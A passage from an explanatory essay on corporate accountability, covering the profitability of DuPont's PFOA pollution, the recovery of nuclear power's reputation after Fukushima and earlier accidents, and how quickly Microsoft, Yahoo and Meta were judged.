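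The class action also depended on a rule that West Virginia's highest court had adopted in an unrelated case in 1999. The rule let people exposed to a dangerous substance recover the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. Most states had no such rule, and a similar case against 3M in Minnesota stalled without one.

The last piece of luck was that the residents' lawyers spent about $70 million of the settlement on collecting health data rather than sending everyone a small cheque. They offered $400 to each resident who would give blood and answer questions, and some 65,000 people took part. In 2012 the panel of scientists used the data to link PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Without those links, the thousands of individual suits would have been worth much less.

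Shapira and Zingales point out that four independent events, each with an even chance, would all occur only 6.25 percent of the time. DuPont was therefore unlucky to be caught in this particular way, but it could have been caught in other ways. Bilott recognised the chemical only because 3M had announced that it would stop making it, after a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator. A different lawyer might have followed up the same announcement. The many reports in 1991 are better evidence of what a manager would have expected in 1984, because they reflect how the whole industry behaved.

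The argument from 3M is also weaker now than in 2017, when Shapira and Zingales's summary cited the company's escape from heavy liability as a sign that polluting had been a reasonable bet. In August 2026, a federal court approved settlements under which 3M and DuPont's successor companies will pay New Jersey up to $1.325 billion over 25 years, according to Fox Rothschild's *Court Approves NJDEP State-Wide PFAS Settlements with 3M and DuPont Entities* (2026). Polluters now seem more likely to be caught eventually than they did in 2017, though catching 3M also took decades.

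### How much the 19 percent depends on its assumptions

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. PFAS, a term used in most of the later settlements, is the family of more than 12,000 long-lasting "forever chemicals" that includes PFOA.

| Assumption | Incinerator, 1984 value | Penalties, 1984 value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales's figures | $19 million | $97 million | 19% |
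| Leaving out the $350 million for study and monitoring | $19 million | $48 million | 39% |
| Interest at 13.5%, inflation at 4.2% | $12 million | $43 million | 27% |
| Interest at 5%, inflation at 2% | $34 million | $304 million | 11% |
| Adding later settlements tied to Washington Works, to 2023 | $19 million | $102 million | 18% |
| Adding all the main PFAS settlements of 2021 to 2025 | $19 million | $144 million | 13% |
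| Adding those of 2026 as well | $19 million | $160 million | 12% |

Interest rates make a large difference because they change both sides of the comparison. The main calculation uses 9.8 percent, the rate on three-month Treasury bills. An appendix to the same article cites 13.5 percent, the rate on ten-year government debt, which is arguably a better match for a decision with consequences decades away and makes polluting look even more attractive. With 5 percent interest and 2 percent inflation, the present value of the penalties triples. The present value of the incinerator's running costs also rises, so the break-even chance falls only to 11 percent. The high interest rates of 1984 therefore strengthened a case for polluting that would have existed without them.

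The $350 million for research and monitoring makes up half the value of the penalties. Counting it as though DuPont paid it all in 2005 makes the legal deterrent look stronger than it was, because monitoring takes years. So does assuming that the incinerator would have removed the whole liability. DuPont had been releasing PFOA for 33 years by 1984, and an incinerator could not have recovered what was already in the ground. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the later claims, the break-even chance would double to nearly 40 percent.

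The treatment of reputation has the opposite effect. Shapira and Zingales set the reputational loss, R, to zero rather than estimating it, arguing that investors seldom punish companies for harming outsiders. This is plausible, but the result is sensitive to that assumption. If bad publicity had cost DuPont about $575 million in 2003, the loss's value in 1984 would have equaled that of all the legal penalties combined, and the break-even chance would have halved.

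The evidence on what the managers expected to pay is also less clear than the article suggests. Insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", which Shapira and Zingales take as proof that DuPont foresaw a large penalty. But they date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what managers expected at the 1984 meeting. That would make it less certain how deliberate the decision was, but it would not undermine the financial argument, because managers who expected a smaller penalty would have had even more reason to pollute.

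A single case cannot show how often pollution is profitable, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim otherwise. They chose DuPont because a rich firm with a good reputation to protect should have been among the easiest to deter. Like the tobacco papers, DuPont's files are public only because the company was caught, so this case may make pollution look less profitable than it usually is.

### What the later settlements add

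DuPont and its successors have settled many more claims since 2017. In January 2021 they agreed to pay $83 million to resolve about 95 pending PFOA cases in Ohio and others not yet filed (DuPont, 2021). In 2023 they promised $1.185 billion to public water systems across the country, according to DuPont, and $110 million to the state of Ohio. Ohio assigned 80 percent of its money to restoring natural resources affected by Washington Works (DuPont, 2023). In August 2025 they settled with New Jersey for $875 million.

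These four settlements have a face value of about $2.25 billion, twice the total that Shapira and Zingales count. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 percent, they add only about $47 million and lower the break-even chance from 19 to 13 percent. Even that drop overstates their importance to the managers who met that May, because most of the money concerns other places and other PFAS chemicals. An incinerator in West Virginia would not have reduced pollution in New Jersey's rivers, for example. If we count only the Ohio cases and the Washington Works share of Ohio's settlement, the chance falls only to 18 percent.

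The newest agreements also delay payment. New Jersey will receive $875 million over 25 years, which has a present value of about $500 million, according to DuPont (2025). In September 2026 the companies agreed to pay North Carolina and eleven local governments $455 million over 15 years, which DuPont (2026) values at about $355 million. That agreement mainly concerns Fayetteville Works, a plant on the Cape Fear River that released PFAS including GenX, DuPont's replacement for PFOA. Officials announced the deal as worth nearly $600 million, but this included a $135 million reserve that the state can use only if the company responsible for the clean-up runs out of money.

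North Carolina DEQ's *Attorney General Jackson, DEQ Secretary Wilson announce nearly $600M deal with DuPont/Chemours* (2026) adds that the clean-up at Fayetteville has already cost nearly $1.2 billion under a 2019 order. If all of that is added to the last row of the table, as though someone had paid it in 2019, the break-even chance is still about 9 percent, because a penalty forty years away has little effect on this kind of calculation, however large it is.

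### What happened to the people who decided

The 19 percent applies to a shareholder who kept the stock for 33 years. The managers were in a better position. According to DuPont's 1984 filing to shareholders, executives held options on about 1.5 million shares, and the bonus pool depended on the company's earnings. Polluting helped earnings immediately, but the penalties could hurt managers personally only if they were still working when the penalties came, or if someone identified them by name as having made the decision.

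To check whether anyone had suffered for the decision, Shapira and Zingales collected the names of the top executives who had sent or received the internal documents. They then searched two large news databases for articles from 1984 to 2015 that mentioned these executives together with terms such as "PFOA", "C8" (another name for the chemical) and "Washington Works". They found no sign that the business executives who made the decision had suffered. The only name that came up several times was Bruce Karrh, the chief medical officer, who later gave evidence and whose department was one of those the business side had overruled. Reporters who wanted a comment asked whoever was running DuPont when they were writing.

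A second search covered the board. Of the 29 directors in 1984, by the article's count (its appendix lists 30), 19 had died or retired from professional life by 2003, when serious press attention began. Coverage did not link the other ten to the scandal. The documents do not show that the board took part in the decision, so the search cannot show whether guilty people escaped. It does test a common theory of corporate governance, that directors monitor a company because a scandal would damage their own careers. Here the scandal came too late to affect most of those careers.

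The press search stopped before the heaviest coverage. The New York Times Magazine's long account of Bilott's campaign appeared in January 2016, and the film *Dark Waters* followed in 2019. Later articles may have named people the earlier ones did not. But by then more than thirty years had passed since the meeting, too late for most of the participants to lose a job over the publicity.

Chad Holliday, the chief executive when the story broke, did not suffer either. He ran DuPont for most of the 2000s and wrote a well-received book on sustainable business. After leaving in 2009, he became chairman of Bank of America and later of Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability. He had not made the 1984 decision, and Shapira and Zingales found no document showing active involvement by any DuPont chief executive. Scientists, lawyers and the heads of the business units knew of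 the danger but seem not to have told the chief executive or the board. Bilott concluded that no one person, event or decision was responsible for the PFOA in the community's water. This makes it hard to blame individuals fairly, and it also protected the people at the top.

DuPont also lengthened the delay. It numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects so that it could collect and shred them. After residents became suspicious, DuPont and the state regulator appointed a team that raised the acceptable level in drinking water from 1 part per billion to 150. The team's leader and DuPont's main PFOA toxicologist both destroyed their notes. The judge had the leader's deleted files recovered, and they showed that she had originally thought 1 part per billion was right.

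### Chemours and the present bill

In 2015, shortly before the first personal injury case went to trial, DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company called Chemours. The judge warned that this would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the move, but they note that it helped DuPont deflect questions. Its press office began referring reporters to Chemours and saying the matter was no longer DuPont's business.

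Chemours soon complained that it had inherited far larger debts than DuPont had admitted. At the spin-off, DuPont estimated that it would owe at most $128 million in the 3,500 injury cases. Nineteen months later it settled them for $671 million, and Chemours paid half, as MarketBeat's *DuPont, Chemours reach agreement over forever chemicals* (2021) reports. Chemours sued, saying that costs at one North Carolina plant alone would exceed $200 million, where DuPont had estimated $2 million. It asked the court either to hold DuPont to its estimates or to order the return of a $3.9 billion dividend that DuPont had taken from it, according to Claims Journal's *DuPont, Chemours Reach Agreement Over 'Forever Chemicals'* (2021).

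The Delaware courts dismissed the suit in 2020, and the companies settled the rest of their dispute in January 2021. Chemours dropped its objections to how DuPont had set it up. In return, it would pay only half of the qualifying costs of past PFAS pollution, for up to twenty years or until the total reached $4 billion. DuPont and Corteva, a seed and pesticide company that had split from DuPont in 2019, would share the other half. Diamantis asks which successor is really the company that did wrong. Here the successors divided the liability by contract. In the New Jersey settlement, Chemours pays 50 percent, DuPont 35.5 percent and Corteva 14.5 percent.

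The companies' names therefore no longer match their histories. E. I. du Pont de Nemours, the company whose managers met in 1984, is now a subsidiary of Corteva called EIDP. The firm that trades as DuPont today has also spun off its electronics business, Qnity, which DuPont says took on some of the old PFAS liabilities. Qnity will reimburse 44 percent of DuPont's share of the North Carolina settlement, or about $55 million, so its shareholders are paying for pollution from a plant that had nothing to do with the business they own.

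Giving Chemours the largest share also creates a risk that it will be unable to pay. In June 2026 Chemours agreed to a federal settlement over four plants, including Washington Works. EPA's *Chemours Settlement Summary* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $450 million and the civil penalty at $22.5 million, which was based on the company's ability to pay. New Jersey and North Carolina insisted that DuPont and Corteva back some of Chemours's promises. In August California's attorney general alleged that the restructuring was a scheme to shift most of the liability onto the company with the fewest assets, according to Roldan (2026) in the trade magazine C&EN. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

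Washington Works continued to pollute after it stopped using PFOA in 2013. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop illegal discharges from the plant into the Ohio River, after more than five years of permit violations. The 2026 federal settlement leaves DuPont's own liability for past PFAS violations unresolved (WDEF, *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M*, 2026). In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to bring PFOA under the Superfund law, which governs who pays to clean up contaminated sites (Holland & Knight, 2026). More claims are therefore likely, and another company may soon share them. Corteva announced in May 2026 that it planned to split in two before the end of the year (*Introducing Vylor*, 2026).

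## Can a condemned person or industry recover its standing, as in nuclear energy?

A condemned person or industry can recover its standing, but usually only partly. In 2022 the American government voided its 1954 ruling against Robert Oppenheimer, and public support for nuclear power in the United States is now near its record despite three famous accidents. But the rulings on Oppenheimer never addressed whether he should have built the atomic bomb, and the company that ran the Fukushima plant is still paying for the disaster.

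### Three official verdicts on Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs, which is why several heads of AI labs now compare themselves with him. On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (1954), the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology, announced that it had voted four to one to deny him access to secret data, though it did not accuse him of leaking anything. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the commissioners relied on supposed flaws in his character, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb.

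In 1963 the same commission gave him its Enrico Fermi Award, a high government honour for work on atomic energy, but did not withdraw its ruling that he was unfit to see its secrets. He died in 1967.

Oppenheimer's admirers campaigned for decades to clear his name. One participant recalls in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Oppenheimer Clearance Removal Vacated* that Senators Patrick Leahy and Jeff Bingaman worked on the effort. In Los Alamos, a memorial committee delivered a packet of material to another senator's office in 2016, according to Gordon in *Energy Secretary Announces Decision To Revoke Security Clearance Of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Unlike Warren Harding, Oppenheimer had the support of a town, a laboratory and several senators.

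In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because the procedure had been biased and had broken the commission's own regulations. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she went further than the order and said that later evidence had affirmed his loyalty. She did not judge the bomb in either document. People who disagree about whether the bombing of Hiroshima was justified can still agree that Oppenheimer deserved a fair hearing.

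### Public opinion through three accidents

American utilities ordered close to forty nuclear reactors a year in 1973 and 1974, and government forecasters expected a thousand to be running by 2000, according to *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power*. In a 1976 poll quoted in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48 percent of Americans wanted more nuclear plants and 31 percent did not.

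In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but consistent majorities accused the operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger. Resources reviewed more than forty polls and found that supporters' lead over opponents of building more plants fell from 26 points to one. By January 1980 it had recovered to 12. Opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident. In October 1978 a Harris poll found 56 percent against a plant in their own community and 35 percent in favour, a sharp reversal of earlier results.

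The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did more lasting damage. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), the sociologist Eugene Rosa describes the American public as supportive before Three Mile Island, ambivalent after it and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. As late as March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favoured it. Rosa attributes this partly to the accidents and partly to the industry's misleading promises of safe operation, cheap electricity and easily managed waste. Utilities had lost interest too, and by 2001 none had ordered a reactor since 1978, the year before Three Mile Island.

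The table combines responses to two questions Gallup has asked over the years. The figures come from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* (2025) and the tables in Gallup (2026).

| Year | Against a plant in their area | For, or not against, a plant in their area | For using nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | 42% | – |
| 1979 (after Three Mile Island) | 60% | 33% | – |
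| 1986 (after Chernobyl) | 73% | 23% | – |
| 1994 | – | – | 57% |
| 2001 | 63% | 34% | evenly split |
| 2007 | 59% | 40% | – |
| 2010 | – | – | 62% |
| 2016 | – | – | 44% |
| 2023 | – | – | 55% |
| 2025 | – | – | 61% |
| 2026 | 53% | 45% | – |

Gallup changed the wording of its question about having a nuclear plant nearby between 1986 and 2001, so small differences between results from before and after the change mean little. The recovery in support since 1986 is too large for wording alone to explain, but a majority still does not want a plant nearby.

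After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, American support for nuclear energy fell significantly in yearly surveys described by Innovation News Network. In Gallup's polls, however, supporters outnumbered opponents until 2015, and the only majority against nuclear energy came in 2016. In 2026, 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32 percent in 2019 and the highest figure since Gallup began asking in 2013.

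In *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, the pollster Ann Bisconti (2026) found higher support, with 77 percent in favour of nuclear energy, compared with about half in 1983. Her survey used an online panel, and her report also advises on how to win more support. It shows that many people hold their views weakly. In 2025 she showed respondents a single chart of how reliably different kinds of power plant run, and the share strongly in favour rose from 29 to 44 percent. Opponents could probably move opinion the other way. In the polls after Three Mile Island, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much the question reassured respondents about safety.

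### Why support returned

Climate change has given supporters of nuclear power an argument that they lacked in the 1970s. In one month of 1999, only 26 percent of Americans favoured building more plants, but 42 percent favoured nuclear power as a way of dealing with the pollution that causes climate change. The argument increased support, but not to a majority. It also does not explain the latest rise well, because support grew most among Republicans, by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, and 79 percent of them would rather the country concentrated on fossil fuels. Climate concern may explain more of the change among Democrats. The share of Democrats who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose by ten points between 2021 and 2026, to 42 percent, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

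Worry about energy supplies and prices is a better-supported cause. Gallup links the low point of 2016 to cheap fuel and suggests that inflation since 2021 helped the recovery. Bisconti found that 44 percent of people who call energy a very serious problem strongly favour nuclear power, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* reports that people in 2025 most often rated reliable and affordable power as extremely important in electricity supply, at 63 percent, compared with 48 percent for energy security and 46 percent for climate. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the share of Americans worrying "a great deal" about energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, while support for nuclear power was rising.

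The nuclear industry has gained rich new advocates in Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which have all pledged to help expand nuclear power because their AI data centres need more electricity than other sources can supply. Their support affects whether anyone builds reactors, but it probably did little to make the public like them. According to Gallup, seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, more than oppose a nuclear plant.

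The evidence on fading memory is mixed. In 2026, 59 percent of Americans aged 55 and over opposed a local plant, compared with 47 percent of those under 35, who were all born after Chernobyl. But only 40 percent of the youngest group wanted more emphasis on nuclear power in general, compared with 44 percent of the oldest. If forgetting were the main cause of the recovery in support, people born after Chernobyl should be the most enthusiastic.

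### The deaths that nuclear power prevented

Supporters of nuclear power also argue that the public had judged it by the wrong standard. Kharecha and Hansen, who both worked at a NASA climate institute, estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. They wrote after Fukushima had led several governments to reconsider their reactors.

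They assumed that without nuclear power, countries would have burned fossil fuels instead. Reactors that ran at more than 65 percent of their capacity would have given way to coal, and the rest to gas, which works out at about 95 percent coal. They then multiplied the electricity by the deaths that each source causes per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. In simplified form:

deaths prevented = E × (0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074)

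Here E is nuclear output in terawatt-hours, and the death rates per terawatt-hour are 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. The bracket comes to about 27 deaths per terawatt-hour. Dividing the paper's figure of 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power by 0.074 gives an output of about 66,000 terawatt-hours, and multiplying that output by 27 gives roughly 1.8 million. The full calculation went country by country and used a higher coal rate for China.

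The assumption about coal is the easiest to dispute. At the same rates, nuclear power would have prevented about 1 million deaths if gas had replaced half of its output, and only about 180,000 if gas had replaced all of it. Kharecha and Hansen reply that most reactors date from before 1990, when efficient gas plants were not yet available, and that renewables other than hydropower supplied very little energy. This defence is reasonable for the past but weaker for their forecasts to 2050, which they call upper limits because renewables could replace much of the nuclear power.

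The death rates are also uncertain. The rate for coal ranges from a quarter of the central figure to four times that figure, so the number of lives saved could be as low as about 450,000 or, as World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* reports, more than 7.5 million. Anyone who thinks low doses of radiation are more dangerous than Kharecha and Hansen assume will also reject their figure of 4,900 deaths from nuclear power. They consider that figure too high, since a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. Even the lowest estimate of lives saved is nearly a hundred times the number of deaths they calculate. They leave out the risk that civil programmes help countries build weapons, because they could not quantify it meaningfully.

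An estimate like this cannot repair a reputation by itself, because the people whom nuclear power saved from a fatal lung disease don't know it, while those who fled Fukushima know who harmed them.

### Who was to blame for Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. More than 20,000 people still cannot return home, according to Zhang's report for the news agency Xinhua (2026).

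Japanese courts have disagreed over whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the 2011 tsunami. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake like the one that caused the 1896 tsunami could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, with a chance of about 20 percent in thirty years. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate used this assessment to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground about ten metres above the sea.

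That June the company's engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and explained that keeping the water out would take a wall about ten metres high. He asked questions and requested more work but made no decision. By early August the company planned to have Japan's civil engineering society examine the assessment first and then to build defences according to its answer, but these had not been built when the tsunami came.

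In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, or $97 billion at the time, in a case brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022). More than half of the sum was for compensating victims, and the rest was for decontamination and dismantling the plant. The court held that the executives could have recognised the danger and that prompt action would very probably have prevented the accident. It did not hold a fifth executive liable because his failure began only in about July 2010, when new orders might have come too late to help.

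The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. Both courts applied the civil standard of proof. The law professor Yoichiro Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* (2025), attributes their disagreement mainly to how much they trusted the 2002 assessment. The District Court treated it as a credible warning and held that the possibility of a catastrophe gave directors a heightened duty of care. The High Court thought it too uncertain, and noted that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted it.

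Each view had supporting evidence, much of which appears in the High Court's judgment on the Courts of Japan website. In the civil engineering society's 2004 survey of experts, seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. Two other Japanese nuclear operators were already preparing on that basis. Yet in 2003 the research body had graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D. One of the engineers who wanted Muto to act also told him that the assessment lacked clear evidence, although science could not rule it out.

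The probability determines how much it was worth spending on protection. An analysis for TEPCO in 2004 put the chance of a ten-metre wave at one of the reactors slightly below one in 100,000 a year. At that rate, an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen has an expected cost of at most 133 million yen a year, which would hardly justify a huge wall. At one in a thousand, the expected cost would be 13.3 billion yen a year. The High Court warned that the method behind such figures was still immature, so the executives had no settled figure to rely on. The court also weighed the danger against TEPCO's legal duty to supply electricity, about 23 percent of which came from its two Fukushima plants.

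Prosecutors had declined to bring criminal charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* (2025). Court-appointed lawyers then tried three former executives for negligence over 44 deaths, mostly of hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March of that year. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former chairman, had died five months earlier.

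The criminal case was harder to prove than the shareholders' suit. The prosecution did not argue that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time, so it had to show that the executives should have shut the plant down. The judges reasoned that a shutdown requires a stronger warning than a less drastic precaution would, and that the 2002 assessment did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami that high.

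Supreme Court judge Koichi Kusano agreed with the result but thought the prosecution might have chosen the wrong charge. TEPCO had the 15.7-metre estimate by April 2008 and did not report it to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every thirteen months. Kusano reasoned that if TEPCO had reported promptly, regulators might have ordered new defences and kept each reactor closed after its next inspection until the work was complete. All of them could then have been off when the tsunami arrived. A charge based on the failure to report would avoid much of the argument over foreseeability, because an executive can have a duty to pass on an alarming estimate without believing it.

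Kusano admitted that regulators might not have acted. Other courts have been more doubtful. The Tokyo High Court ruled in January 2024 that the state owed victims nothing, because nobody had shown that regulatory action would have prevented the accident (Japan's Ministry of Justice, 2024). Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained that the 2025 decision means nobody can ever be liable, since predicting tsunamis is still impossible (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

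So far the company has borne the cost, as DuPont did. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accidents even if it was not at fault, and TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without taxpayers' money. It lost 454.2 billion yen in the year to March 2026 because of the cost of dismantling the plant (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss*, 2026). In August it settled with 176 evacuees and apologised for the irreparable damage they had suffered (nuclear-news, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

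Executives are easier to hold accountable when a scandal breaks while they are still in office. In September 2026, as Japan was reviving nuclear power, two top executives of a plant operator resigned after a scandal over falsified earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

### Why the tobacco companies have not recovered

Nuclear power recovered because people could compare it with coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Society has to get its electricity from somewhere, whereas a smoker can quit without needing a harmful substitute. Reactors also do most of their harm when something goes wrong, so the industry can promise safer designs, but cigarettes kill people who use them as intended.

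Nuclear power also gained supporters who had no part in its past, as climate scientists, technology companies and governments short of energy found new reasons to want it. They could support the technology without defending TEPCO or Metropolitan Edison, and the recovery has mostly been the technology's rather than the companies'. The tobacco companies have found few such allies, and Judge Kessler's findings make it hard to call them merely unlucky or mistaken. However, the two industries may differ less in honesty than in how much dishonesty has been proven. TEPCO kept an alarming estimate to itself for almost three years, and Hamabe points out that Japanese plaintiffs have no equivalent of American discovery to help them look for more evidence.

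The tobacco industry has come closest to the nuclear argument with Philip Morris International's request to advertise its nicotine pouches as less risky than cigarettes. The pouches may well be less risky, and smokers who switched might live longer, but the company is asking for credit while it still sells cigarettes.

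## How quickly were the early internet firms judged again?

Courts or legislators condemned Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook within about three to ten years of the conduct in question. The cigarette makers settled with the states 45 years after the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. At each of the three internet-era firms, a founder was still chief executive when the judgement came and had to answer for the company in person.

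### Microsoft and Bill Gates

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on the great majority of personal computers. Netscape, a start-up, made a popular web browser that worked on many kinds of computer. If programmers wrote software for the browser, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief executive, had warned colleagues about this in a May 1995 memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave". Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows, and its contracts stopped computer makers from removing it.

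Government lawyers built much of their case on Microsoft's email. When they questioned Gates on video in the late summer of 1998, he disputed the meaning of ordinary words and said he did not recall messages he had sent. The lawyers later played the recordings in court alongside the messages.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken antitrust law, and in June he ordered the company to split in two. A year later, an appeals court cancelled the split and removed Jackson, who had secretly given interviews to reporters during the case. But all seven appeals judges upheld his central finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. The Justice Department then settled for limits on the company's conduct that expired in 2011.

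Business executives kept admiring Microsoft despite Jackson's damning findings of fact. Early in 2000, when the findings were already public, *Fortune*'s raters ranked it second among America's most admired companies. In 2025 it came second in the magazine's worldwide list, behind Apple. Programmers and rivals had feared Microsoft more, and they probably relaxed because Google came to dominate search and Microsoft failed in smartphones. No new evidence cleared the company, and the finding against it still stands.

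Gates's own reputation changed more. He stepped down as chief executive in January 2000 and became best known for his foundation's work on global health. In 2019 an international YouGov survey named him the most admired man in the world. That October, The New York Times reported that he had met Jeffrey Epstein several times, beginning in 2011, after Epstein's 2008 conviction for procuring a minor for prostitution. Gates later called the meetings "a huge mistake". The meetings had nothing to do with Microsoft, whose standing did not visibly suffer; by then the public judged Gates and the company separately.

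### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used his Yahoo email account to send notes to a pro-democracy website in New York. The notes described a government order on how newspapers should handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for providing state secrets to foreigners.

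The evidence against Yahoo came, unusually, from the court's judgment against Shi, which listed the account information Yahoo had provided among the proof. Shi's prosecutors had no reason to hide the company's help, so exposing it took no lawsuit or internal leak. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders publicised the judgment in September 2005.

Yahoo worsened its position in February 2006, when its top lawyer, Michael Callahan, told Congress that the company had not known what the Chinese investigation was about. In July 2007 a human rights group published the authorities' written request, which mentioned state secrets. Callahan and Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder and chief executive, apologised before a House committee that November, with Shi's mother sitting behind them. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, told them, "While technologically and financially you are giants, morally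 you are pygmies."

Yahoo argued that its staff in China had to obey Chinese law or risk prison themselves. This was a real difficulty, though Yahoo had chosen to offer email in a country where such requests were foreseeable. It settled with the families of Shi and another jailed user a week after the hearing. Shi left prison in 2013, almost six years after the apology.

### How Facebook lost its admirers

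*Time* magazine made Mark Zuckerberg its Person of the Year in 2010 for connecting more than half a billion people through Facebook. The next year many commentators credited the site with helping Egyptian protesters to organise. The first large reversal came in March 2018, when newspapers reported that a personality quiz had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. The data had gone to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, $5 billion over its handling of privacy.

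A second reversal followed in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's reports showed that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Facebook renamed itself Meta weeks later.

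Public opinion of technology companies had already become less favourable by then. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Americans thought these companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent a negative one. By 2019 the figures were 50 percent and 33 percent. Gallup, which asks about confidence in large technology companies, found that 32 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot in 2020 and 24 percent in 2025. The two questions differ too much to form a single series, and neither is specifically about Meta, but both show a decline. Most of the drop in Pew's figures came before Haugen's documents became public.

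By 2026, people judged Meta more harshly over children's safety. When a federal court in California chose jurors for a trial that August, none of the candidates would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

### The Los Angeles trial

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old Californian, whom the court called K.G.M. or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram later, while still under its minimum age of 13. She told the jury that she compared herself with others, ran to the school bathroom to check her "likes", and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

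The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, internet companies are not legally responsible for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw.

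The jury saw internal documents about Meta's pursuit of young users, including one that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Zuckerberg testified that the safety of young users had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. His question is a weak answer to a claim about addiction, since smokers also keep buying cigarettes. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors did not find him credible.

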